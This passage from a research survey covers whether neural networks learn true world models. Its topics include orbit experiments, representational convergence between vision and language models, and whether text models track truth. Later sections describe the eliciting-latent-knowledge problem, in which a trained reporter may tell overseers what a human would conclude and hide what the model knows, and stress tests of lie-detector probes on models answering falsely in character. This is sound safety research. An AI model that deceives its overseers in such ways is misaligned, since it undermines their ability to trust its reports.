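A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have learned the mass from the planet's positions. The force depends on that mass, so one might object that the test was unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labeled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within a system, so a network that had learned the inverse-square law could use those two points to predict the force at the others. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the motion, and recovered the formula *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which is still wrong.

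Finally, they gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. Language models have since become much better at physics, and the best models of 2026 can do research-level calculations. The orbit experiments are therefore evidence about what a network learns from predicting the next step in narrow data, not about what neural networks can do.

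### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, like a word. Training starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so the lists for neighboring intervals are at first no more alike than those for distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which intervals are close together.

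The network learned this map only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained network's token lists and got an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that cannot recover distances accurately will have trouble learning a law that depends on distance, although they acknowledge that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form. In their experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

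They then had networks read and predict the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made the map unnecessary, but small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks better at handling such errors. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted better than the ones that used tokens, whatever the size of the dataset.

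Even so, a network that could use 100 past positions represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly but did not represent force precisely. The shape included the length and width of the ellipse, and a vector that gives its orientation and how elongated it is. When limited to two past positions, the network represented force precisely but not the shape of the orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
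|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The mathematics of motion explains why two positions favor force. If the time between observations is a short interval Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

**r**ₙₑₓₜ ≈ 2**r**ₙₒᵥᵥ − **r**ₗₐₛₜ + **a**(Δ*t*)²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at a constant speed. The last term corrects for its acceleration **a**, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions can make an accurate prediction by calculating this correction. A network given 100 positions can instead fit one ellipse to all of them and continue along it.

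The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. The straight-line part of the formula alone more than doubles independent errors in the two positions, whereas errors in 100 positions partly cancel when a network fits a single ellipse to them. Someone selecting networks only by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that represented ellipses.

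What this network learned is not false, since a planet subject only to its sun's gravity does move in an ellipse. The ellipse's parameters are also arguably among the variables that generated the data. Liu and colleagues chose each simulated orbit's size, elongation and orientation at random, then used the law of gravity to compute the path. Vafa and colleagues calculated the planets' positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. If a world model has to recover the variables that generated the data, a network that represents the ellipse has recovered some of them.

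The laws of force and motion still apply when two planets pass close to each other or a spacecraft fires its engine, but the path is no longer a single ellipse. Neither set of simulations included such cases. Every planet in the ten million solar systems moved in an ellipse, so nothing in the data favored learning forces over ellipses, and more orbits of the same kind would not have changed that. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with the force law would also generalize to radically different conditions, but they describe this as speculation.

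The experiment also shows how the simplest adequate description can depend on a network's design. A network limited to two positions gains little from a method that averages over a long history. But Liu and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the two solutions, and the network with 100 positions may have learned ellipses because they predict better. In that case, accuracy and design determined which true description it learned, and a simplicity bias may have played little part.

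Other changes to training have improved predictions of position more than predictions of force. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained networks similar to Vafa's on 100,000 orbits. Training a network to also predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced its average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.14 in one set of runs. After fine-tuning on a few force labels, agreement between the predicted and true force directions was 0.34 for the ordinary network and 0.54 for the best alternative, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The force comparison used only one training run of each network.

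Building in more physics can work better. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network with the laws of motion built into its design. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) leaves open whether larger predictive networks would find such mechanisms without help, and recommends designing networks and training objectives that encourage them. People supply some of the knowledge in these approaches, as Zhang, Chen and Chen did by adding extra units to their physics networks.

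### What a successful probe leaves open

Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which can show that a network represents a quantity but not that the network uses it. They did not alter the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted path would change, as others had done with the board in Othello-GPT. The formula for the next position gives some reason to think the network given two positions uses the force, since an accurate prediction requires the acceleration in some form. The evidence that a network given 100 positions uses the ellipse is less direct, because that network could make the same prediction in several ways.

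Garg's point about baselines also applies here. All of Liu's simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. An R² of 0.9 for the less favored description might mean that the network partly computed that description, or only that the description is fairly easy to estimate from the positions. The rise from 0.9 to 0.999 is more informative than either number alone, because the planets were the same and only the context length differed.

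Liu and colleagues also point out that people have to know what to look for before they can train a probe. For example, the first linear probes of Othello-GPT failed only because they were trained to label pieces as black or white. Vafa's test has the same limitation, because someone has to specify the states in advance. A network could have a correct but unfamiliar description of its data, and both methods might miss it.

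### The same function with different internals

A network that computes exactly the right function may still do so in a disorderly way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its color. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the small networks that drew them. The researchers gave the second network the same layout and random weights, then trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

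The evolved and trained networks produced skulls that looked the same. Because each network's input is only a position, the researchers could draw every unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures became symmetrical in early layers, and the same units shaped both sides of the skull. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular until the final layer, where symmetry appeared. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense.

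Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes the two sides separately, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. Results were similar for two other images and for networks with the usual ReLU units. The researchers also checked that they had not overlooked an orderly pattern spread across several units.

A bias toward simple functions does not favor either of these two networks, because they produce the same picture, and here gradient descent led to the messier way of computing it. But the training data included every pixel of the skull, so learning the symmetry would not have helped the network. If it had been trained on one side and only part of the other, a symmetrical computation would have helped it fill in the rest. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very small and do not claim that gradient descent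 always produces such results. They suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their behavioral evidence includes addition mistakes by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found much tidier internal representations in networks that had to predict new sequences. They generated data from five hidden processes running side by side and combined the five outputs into a single token at each step. The tokens didn't reveal that there were five processes. Tracking the processes separately takes two dimensions each, or ten in total, while tracking every combination of their states takes 242. The trained transformers used about ten dimensions, with a separate set for each process, although they had room for many more.

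In another experiment, the processes were not fully independent, so tracking them separately made predictions less accurate. The transformers still learned the separate representation first and added further dimensions only later in training. This preference for separate representations is close to the kind of bias a world model needs, because it concerns the internal variables and not just the output. It led the networks to the true variables when the hidden processes were independent, but initially led them to a simpler description that left out real connections when they were not.

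## Whether agreement between models is a sign of truth

For board games and simulated orbits, researchers can check a network against a full list of the underlying variables. No such list exists for photographs or ordinary text, so researchers compare networks with one another instead. Separately trained networks often have similar internal representations, and some researchers take this as a sign that the networks are approaching the same correct picture of the world.

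### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that more capable networks recover more of the reality that produces them.

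The main evidence comes from comparing vision models, which are trained on images, with language models, which are trained on text. Both kinds of model turn an input into a list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbors if their lists are similar. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the experimenters found the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score, called neighbor overlap here, is the average fraction of these ten neighbors that the two models share.

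Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten, although unrelated models would share only about 0.1 neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with various designs and training methods. The models that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. The paper also estimated how similar colors are from how often they occur near each other in CIFAR-10 images. The result roughly matched both human color perception and the arrangement of color words in language models.

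Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for a network that has to solve many tasks, an idea related to the multi-task theorem of Zhang, Chen and Chen. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to compute the best representation, if there is one. Third, because a larger network could also compute many needlessly complicated representations, they suggest that a simplicity bias leads different networks to the same simple solution. They expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

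This last cause would have to act on how a network computes its function, since the two networks that drew the same skull had very different internals. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) is a mathematical study of what structure is common to all abstract machines that produce the same behavior.

### The idealized argument

Huh and colleagues also describe a simplified world in which networks would provably converge. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data and a suitable network, the similarity between its representations of *a* and *b* becomes, apart from a constant,

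log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of *a* and *b*. Suppose that ducks and ponds each make up 1% of observations. If they were unrelated, a nearby pair would be a duck and a pond 0.01% of the time. If the actual figure is 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and the similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. Because every event has one picture and one sentence, the figures are the same for pictures and sentences, so a vision model and a language model would end up with the same similarities.

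Real observations don't correspond to events one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect this loss of information to limit how far models can agree. In support of this, they found that language models' representations matched those of vision models better for detailed captions than for short ones.

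Even in the simplified world, the networks would converge on how often pairs of things occur together, which may leave out how the world works. In the stairwell example, neither switch predicts the lamp on its own, so statistics about pairs would not reveal that the switches control it.

### Correcting for chance similarity

Neighbor overlap considers only the nearest inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a more global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another, and scores the match from 0 to 1. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) notes that Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend with CKA.

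Models can also get a high CKA score by chance. If we match pictures with random captions, the expected score for *n* pictures is

√(*d*₁*d*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are roughly the numbers of dimensions that the two models' representations really use. With 1,024 pictures, the chance score is about 0.10 if both models use 100 dimensions and 0.39 if both use 400. Larger models can therefore seem more alike just because they use more dimensions. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

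Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. If *c* is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, a raw score *s* becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if *s* is below *c*.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the pairs increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbors but not on how far apart the neighbors were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only in their local neighborhoods.

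*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the calibration itself can remove a trend. Suppose the best-matching layers of two models have a CKA score of 0.40, where chance would give 0.05, and chance would give 0.35 in some other pair of layers. The researchers also take the highest score from the shuffled comparisons, so *c* will be close to 0.35. The calibrated score is then about 0.08, but it would have been about 0.37 if they had compared only the best-matching layers.

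Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The numbers below are average rank correlations between a language model's size and its CKA score with vision models.

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the largest chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

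Some of their results complicate this reply. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which they had not predicted. There were only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend. Huh and colleagues had also clipped extreme values before comparing models. Without clipping, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed for both CKA (from 0.70 to −1.00) and neighbor overlap (from 0.84 to −0.92), so the evidence that larger models share more neighbors depends partly on clipping.

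### Which structure the models share

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison between neighbor overlap and CKA mixes up two questions, because neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the questions, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the inputs in each model with the network of links that has the shortest total length, then counts the links that two models share.

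All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. then required the models to agree on distances too. When they cut the value of a shared link by about 60% for a 10% difference in length, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score kept 35%. When they made the same cut for a 1% difference, both scores kept about 6%, and the advantage of larger models faded. On this account, models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

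The global half of that conclusion is less secure. The shortest network always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were of this kind. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but they could not establish that these links became more common with size.

Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of examples in the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures and captions, and the overlap fell sharply unless the number of neighbors grew in proportion. The study concludes that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger dataset. In their own test, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085, or about one neighbor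 in a hundred, with 16,384. But the overlap expected from unrelated models fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times.

Bangachev and colleagues explain why models might agree on neighbors but not on distances. They suppose that a model represents each object as a combination of a few attributes. A duck and a gull share many attributes, such as feathers and webbed feet, so they are close in any good model. But one model may give more weight to feathers and another to feet, which changes the distances. In support, they found that attributes extracted from different models often matched better than the original representations did. Language models also agreed more with other text models on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if limited data adds noise to what each model learns.

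### Similarity between untrained networks

Two networks can be very similar without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 800 problems in math, science, common sense and truthfulness. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights, it also tested copies with random weights. The average CKA score was 0.864 between random networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbor overlap was also higher for the random networks (0.592 against 0.435).

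A random network has learned nothing about the world, so its similarity to other random networks must come from its design and from receiving the same text. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity reflects shared designs and shared data. But trained networks may be similar for different reasons than random ones are. Training could replace an uninformative similarity with a smaller but more informative one, and comparing the average similarity of random and trained networks cannot rule this out.

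The models' representations were also more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA scores were 0.067 higher on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved than on problems that at least ten solved. The models with about 70 billion weights did not change this pattern. Math problems were an exception, with scores 0.122 lower on the hard ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. If agreement came mainly from representing the world correctly, it should be greatest where the models give correct answers, but in this study that was true only for math.

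### From agreement to truth

Even strong agreement supports a conclusion only if the models could easily have disagreed. Suppose that two models each learn the true structure of their data with a probability of 0.6, and otherwise learn one of ten equally likely false ones. If their results are independent, both are right with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both learn the same false structure with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/10 = 0.016. If they agree, the structure is therefore true with a probability of 0.36/0.376, or about 0.96.

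Now suppose that a shared bias fixes both choices, so that the models always agree. The probability that their choice is true then stays at 0.6. In intermediate cases, the bias fixes both choices some of the time, and the models choose independently the rest of the time.

| How often a shared bias fixes both choices | Probability that the agreed structure is true |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.96 |
| 10% of the time | 0.88 |
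| 50% of the time | 0.70 |
| Always | 0.60 |

A shared bias can do more harm if it steers models toward one particular false structure. If each model has a 40% chance of learning the true structure and otherwise learns the same false one, agreement between two models lowers the probability that they are right from 0.40 to 0.31, even if their results are independent. Similarly, comparing the image networks that all ignored the vehicles would have shown that they relied on the digits, but not that they had missed half of the data.

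The explanation by Huh and colleagues faces a difficulty because networks share the simplicity bias. If that bias is why they converge, they would converge on a simple structure whether or not it was true. Their agreement would then add nothing to whatever reason we already had for thinking that simple structures are true. Convergence caused by the demands of many tasks would be better evidence, since the tasks depend on the world and can rule out false structures. We can't tell which cause is responsible by measuring similarity alone.

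### What a shared representation represents

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models cannot settle what either model represents. They rely on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that part of a network becomes active whenever the input shows a dog, but also when it shows a horse in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". A second network with the same pattern of activity would agree with the first perfectly, but their agreement would not show which interpretation is right.

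Landau and Keren think the answer depends partly on what a representation does, including how later parts of the network use it. They recommend studying the mechanisms inside networks, as researchers did when they altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Usama and Chang tried something similar by training a probe to tell from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct. The probe was right 66% of the time on other models, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the information the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, but the probe had found little shared information to remove.

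Landau and Keren acknowledge that the hypothesis also has a more modest reading. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be anything that labels observations, with no further physical meaning. Models would then converge on the statistics of their observations, which would not necessarily reveal the variables behind those observations.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share a structure, take no position on whether it is accurate, and reject the claim that it represents the fundamental nature of reality. Their example is dragons, which models represent similarly even though dragons don't exist. English and Portuguese models both place the word for "dragon" near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and vision models place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents and monsters.

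### Agreement across kinds of data

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a shared bias doesn't explain agreement well when the models learned from very different data, such as images and text. Nothing in the design of a vision model or a language model connects the word "truck" with pictures of trucks, so any match between them must come from the data. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Schnaus and others that matched the two kinds of model without any paired examples, using only the pattern of similarities within each. The method labeled CIFAR-10 images with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Random language networks that read the same text are also similar to each other, but that similarity could not produce this result.

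This is a good reply to the idea that the design of the networks explains all the agreement, but it is weaker against biases in the data, because people choose what to photograph and write about. Ramidi and Scharp also mention human brains and conditions on Earth as possible shared causes. Images that no photographer composed would make a better test. They cite a comparison of satellite images of neighborhoods with a language model's descriptions of the same places, which found a median similarity of about 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the method first searched for the transformations that made the two sets match best, so this number also needs to be compared with the similarity the method would find by chance.

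The models in these comparisons are also less varied than they may seem. All 204 pairs in the tests by Gröger's and You's groups consisted of two transformers. The 78 vision models varied more in design, but they all learned from images. Agreement between models that differ in both design and data would be stronger evidence of truth, especially if people had done little to select the data.

The models' agreement across kinds of data is mostly about which things resemble each other, for example that trucks are more like cars than like frogs. That similarity is probably real, and a shared bias is an unlikely explanation for the agreement. But a world model also has to recover the variables that generated the data, and two models can do this correctly without resembling each other. The network that represented a planet's ellipse and the one that represented the force on the planet had both learned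 something true, but their internals might have had little in common.

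## Whether models trained on text track the world or what people say

A model trained on text learns to predict what people write, and people write falsehoods and fiction as well as truths. The variables that generated the text therefore include the writers' beliefs. A network that represented exactly who believes what about the shape of the earth would have recovered something real, much as the orbit network did by representing ellipses. The dispute is about whether a simplicity bias also leads a text model to represent the facts separately from what people say about them.

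### Why truth might compress better than error

A simplicity bias may favor truth because many texts depend on the same facts. Maps, train timetables and tax records, for example, all reflect that Paris is in France, so a network that stores this fact once can use it to predict all of them. Mistakes often have no such common cause. If one writer puts Paris in Belgium and another puts it in Spain, the network has to store each mistake separately.

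*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) puts this argument in terms of description length. Suppose a text contains 5,000 math problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. If each wrong solution is picked at random from 12 possibilities, memorizing the picks takes about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12) per problem, or about 18,000 bits in total. If all the wrong solutions follow one false rule, the network only has to store that rule. We would therefore expect networks to resist learning random errors but not systematic ones.

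However, a network that predicted this text as well as possible would give each correct solution a probability of one half, because half of the solutions are correct. Training rewards matching the frequencies in the text, so the network can favor correct solutions only where it fails to match those frequencies or has to extrapolate to new problems.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on texts of this kind, with problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. The main score is the probability the network gives the correct solution, as a share of the total it gives to that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A network that matches the frequencies in the texts would score 50%. The last column shows a more common measure, how often the network rates the correct solution above the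 one wrong solution in the text.

| Weights | Correct share, one false rule | Correct share, scattered errors | Correct solution rated higher, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 43.5% | 18.6% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 45.8% | 31.6% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 46.4% | 44.1% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 48.8% | 59.0% | 87.4% |

The largest network favored the truth over scattered errors, but not over a consistent false rule. Small networks put much of their probability on solutions that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean that they favored errors. The scores for the false rule were slightly below 50% mainly because its solutions were shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

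The last column exaggerates the preference for truth. If a network gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the rest among 12 errors, the correct solution will win every comparison with a single error, even though the network has no preference for truth. An earlier version of the paper used this measure to argue that networks resist false rules more when the rules take longer to describe, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim. With two false rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of comparisons rather than 47%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. In a more direct test, a false rule for multiplication added an error from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. A longer table makes the rule more complex, but it did not raise the correct solution's share of the probability. In the 86-million-weight network, that share was 55.6% for the shortest table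 and 51.3% for the longest.

Whether the network could predict the errors mattered more. In networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct share was 54% to 57% when the errors were random and about 50% when they followed one rule. It was 43% to 45% when a single digit in the problem determined which of many errors appeared. Even in that last case, the correct solution was more probable than the particular error the digit determined.

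These experiments are strong evidence that next-token training does not favor truth itself. They are weaker evidence about ordinary text, because the experimenters made the false rules as consistent as the true ones. In one test they replaced every "France" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on, and networks did not favor the original paragraphs. In ordinary text, people who hold a false belief rarely change everything else they write to fit it, so other text often contradicts the belief.

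### Majorities and experts

Scattered errors can also cancel out. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who wrote about fictional people and places, each right about only 20% of the facts. A small language model trained on their writing was right over 80% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer. The experts made different mistakes, so the true answer was usually the most common one even though most experts got it wrong.

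This fails when people share a misconception, but most of the text can still be correct if people write more about what they know. Suppose 90 people share a false belief about lie detectors and write one sentence each, while ten psychologists know better and write 20 sentences each. Then 200 of the 290 sentences are correct. Abreu and colleagues found that models trained on data from such specialists could do better than any of them, provided there were enough specialists and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

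A model might also combine facts that different people know. If one writer knows which town a singer comes from and another knows which country the town is in, a model could work out the singer's country. Abreu and colleagues suggest that a simplicity bias helps, because storing the separate facts and a way to combine them can be simpler than memorizing every combination. This is probably the most direct way a simplicity bias could take a text model beyond what people have written. But a model can combine false beliefs just as well, so the original facts still have to be right.

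### Modeling the writers

Where writers disagree, a network can often predict text better by inferring who is writing. Andreas demonstrated this in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its articles came from authors who believed one set of claims, a third from authors who believed another, and a third from authors who believed both, including the contradictions. A network trained on 10,000 short articles wrote new ones in about the same proportions. A probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations halfway through an article. Andreas concludes that we should not expect such a model to have beliefs of its own, only to represent the beliefs of the authors it imitates.

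A model could still track truth by learning which writers are truthful. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose that models learn to recognize a group of generally truthful writers who share features such as a formal style. To test this, they invented arithmetic symbols, gave each two meanings, and randomly chose one as the true meaning. Some simulated writers nearly always used the true meanings, and others the false ones. When a new writer had used the true meanings of three symbols, the model predicted the true meaning of a fourth. It did not do so reliably when the training text had no consistently truthful group. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever writer it was imitating.

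The true and false meanings were about equally easy to compute, so the experiment could not show whether truth is simpler, and Joshi and colleagues leave that question open. Their model learned to group writers. The same mechanism would work if one group were consistently wrong in the same way, and the model could not determine from the text which group was right.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show when it pays to track reliability. Each of their training examples makes two claims, which are either both correct or both random. Suppose that a proportion ρ of the examples are correct. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is saves

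−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the second claim. This is one bit if half the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. A small transformer trained on the 99% version memorized the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps. Only after about 7,500 steps did it represent whether the first claim was correct, and it then became less confident about the second claim when the first was wrong.

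The correct answer in these experiments is just the most frequent one, so the network would have treated a popular falsehood the same way. The researchers also found that events labeled false occur together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so many of these "false" events may be ones the article correctly says did not happen.

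### A translator or a simulator

Even if a model represents the facts, people may be unable to get it to report them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any series of actions. If a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, an accurate predictor must somehow represent the trick, even though the forecast video looks normal. The developers then train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

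People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator finds the variables in the predictor that correspond to the diamond and puts them into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two reporters give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases. If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does.

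A simplicity bias seems to favor the translator because it only has to encode how the predictor represents each human concept, while the simulator has to include a complete model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing complex reporters during training.

Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on human reasoning, which stays the same as the predictor grows. But the translator may have to connect human concepts with increasingly unfamiliar ones. For example, someone might ask how many people are in a room that the predictor represents as atoms or fields. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe and the translator takes 1% as many bits as the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 million bits, the translator takes 1 million and is simpler than the simulator, but if the predictor takes 10 billion,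 the translator takes 100 million and is more complex.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the physics example is unrealistic and that the complexity could not grow forever. One reply is that the translator only has to cover knowledge the predictor uses, so it should not need to be much more complex than the predictor and the human concepts combined. Even with this limit, the penalty still fails, because the predictor itself can be far more complex than a model of human reasoning.

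Penalizing computation time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through each case as a person would. The penalty fails if imitating the person takes little enough computation in the training cases. The researchers found possible counterexamples to all their proposals but were unsure whether the problem was fundamentally difficult. Others later suggested detecting a simulator by giving the system extra tasks that involve predicting people. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* argues that training could produce a scrambled simulator that does badly on those tasks and still gives the answers a person would.

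The argument from simplicity is even weaker for language models. It assumes that the simulator is complex because it needs a model of human reasoning, but a language model trained on human text must already model much of that reasoning. A reporter could read the answer a human would give from the model's activations as easily as the true answer, and perhaps more easily, since the human answer is closer to what the model learned to predict.

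### Probes for truth

Researchers have looked for facts inside language models with truth probes, which learn to separate true statements from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence in *The Geometry of Truth* that models represent truth along a single direction in their activations (recounted in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). A probe that used this direction worked across topics and sentence structures. But in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier probes failed when the statements contained "not", and argued that such probes also face conceptual problems.

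Poulis and colleagues traced this failure to the choice of layer. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, they trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In some early layers, the probes got the negated statements almost exactly backwards, but in the middle layers they classified them well. A probe trained on simple sums could also separate true from false statements about cities, which is good evidence that it found something more general than facts about one topic.

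The probes did much worse on statements that took several steps to check. A probe trained on claims about which of two cities are in a country was barely better than chance on claims about five cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that probes worked better on statements joined by "and" than on those joined by "or". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles such results by proposing that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one kind of truth.

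Even a probe that works on many topics may not be detecting truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer 1,486 questions twice, once correctly as ordinary assistants and once falsely as characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or an astronomer who believes that the sun circles the earth. They then placed both answers after the instruction to play the character, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting the instruction.

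In another task, only the wrong answer followed the instructions. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". The scores below are for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. A score of 1 means the probe always rated correct answers above wrong ones, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always rated them below.

| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | Only the wrong answer follows instructions |
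|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus cases where instructions require false answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

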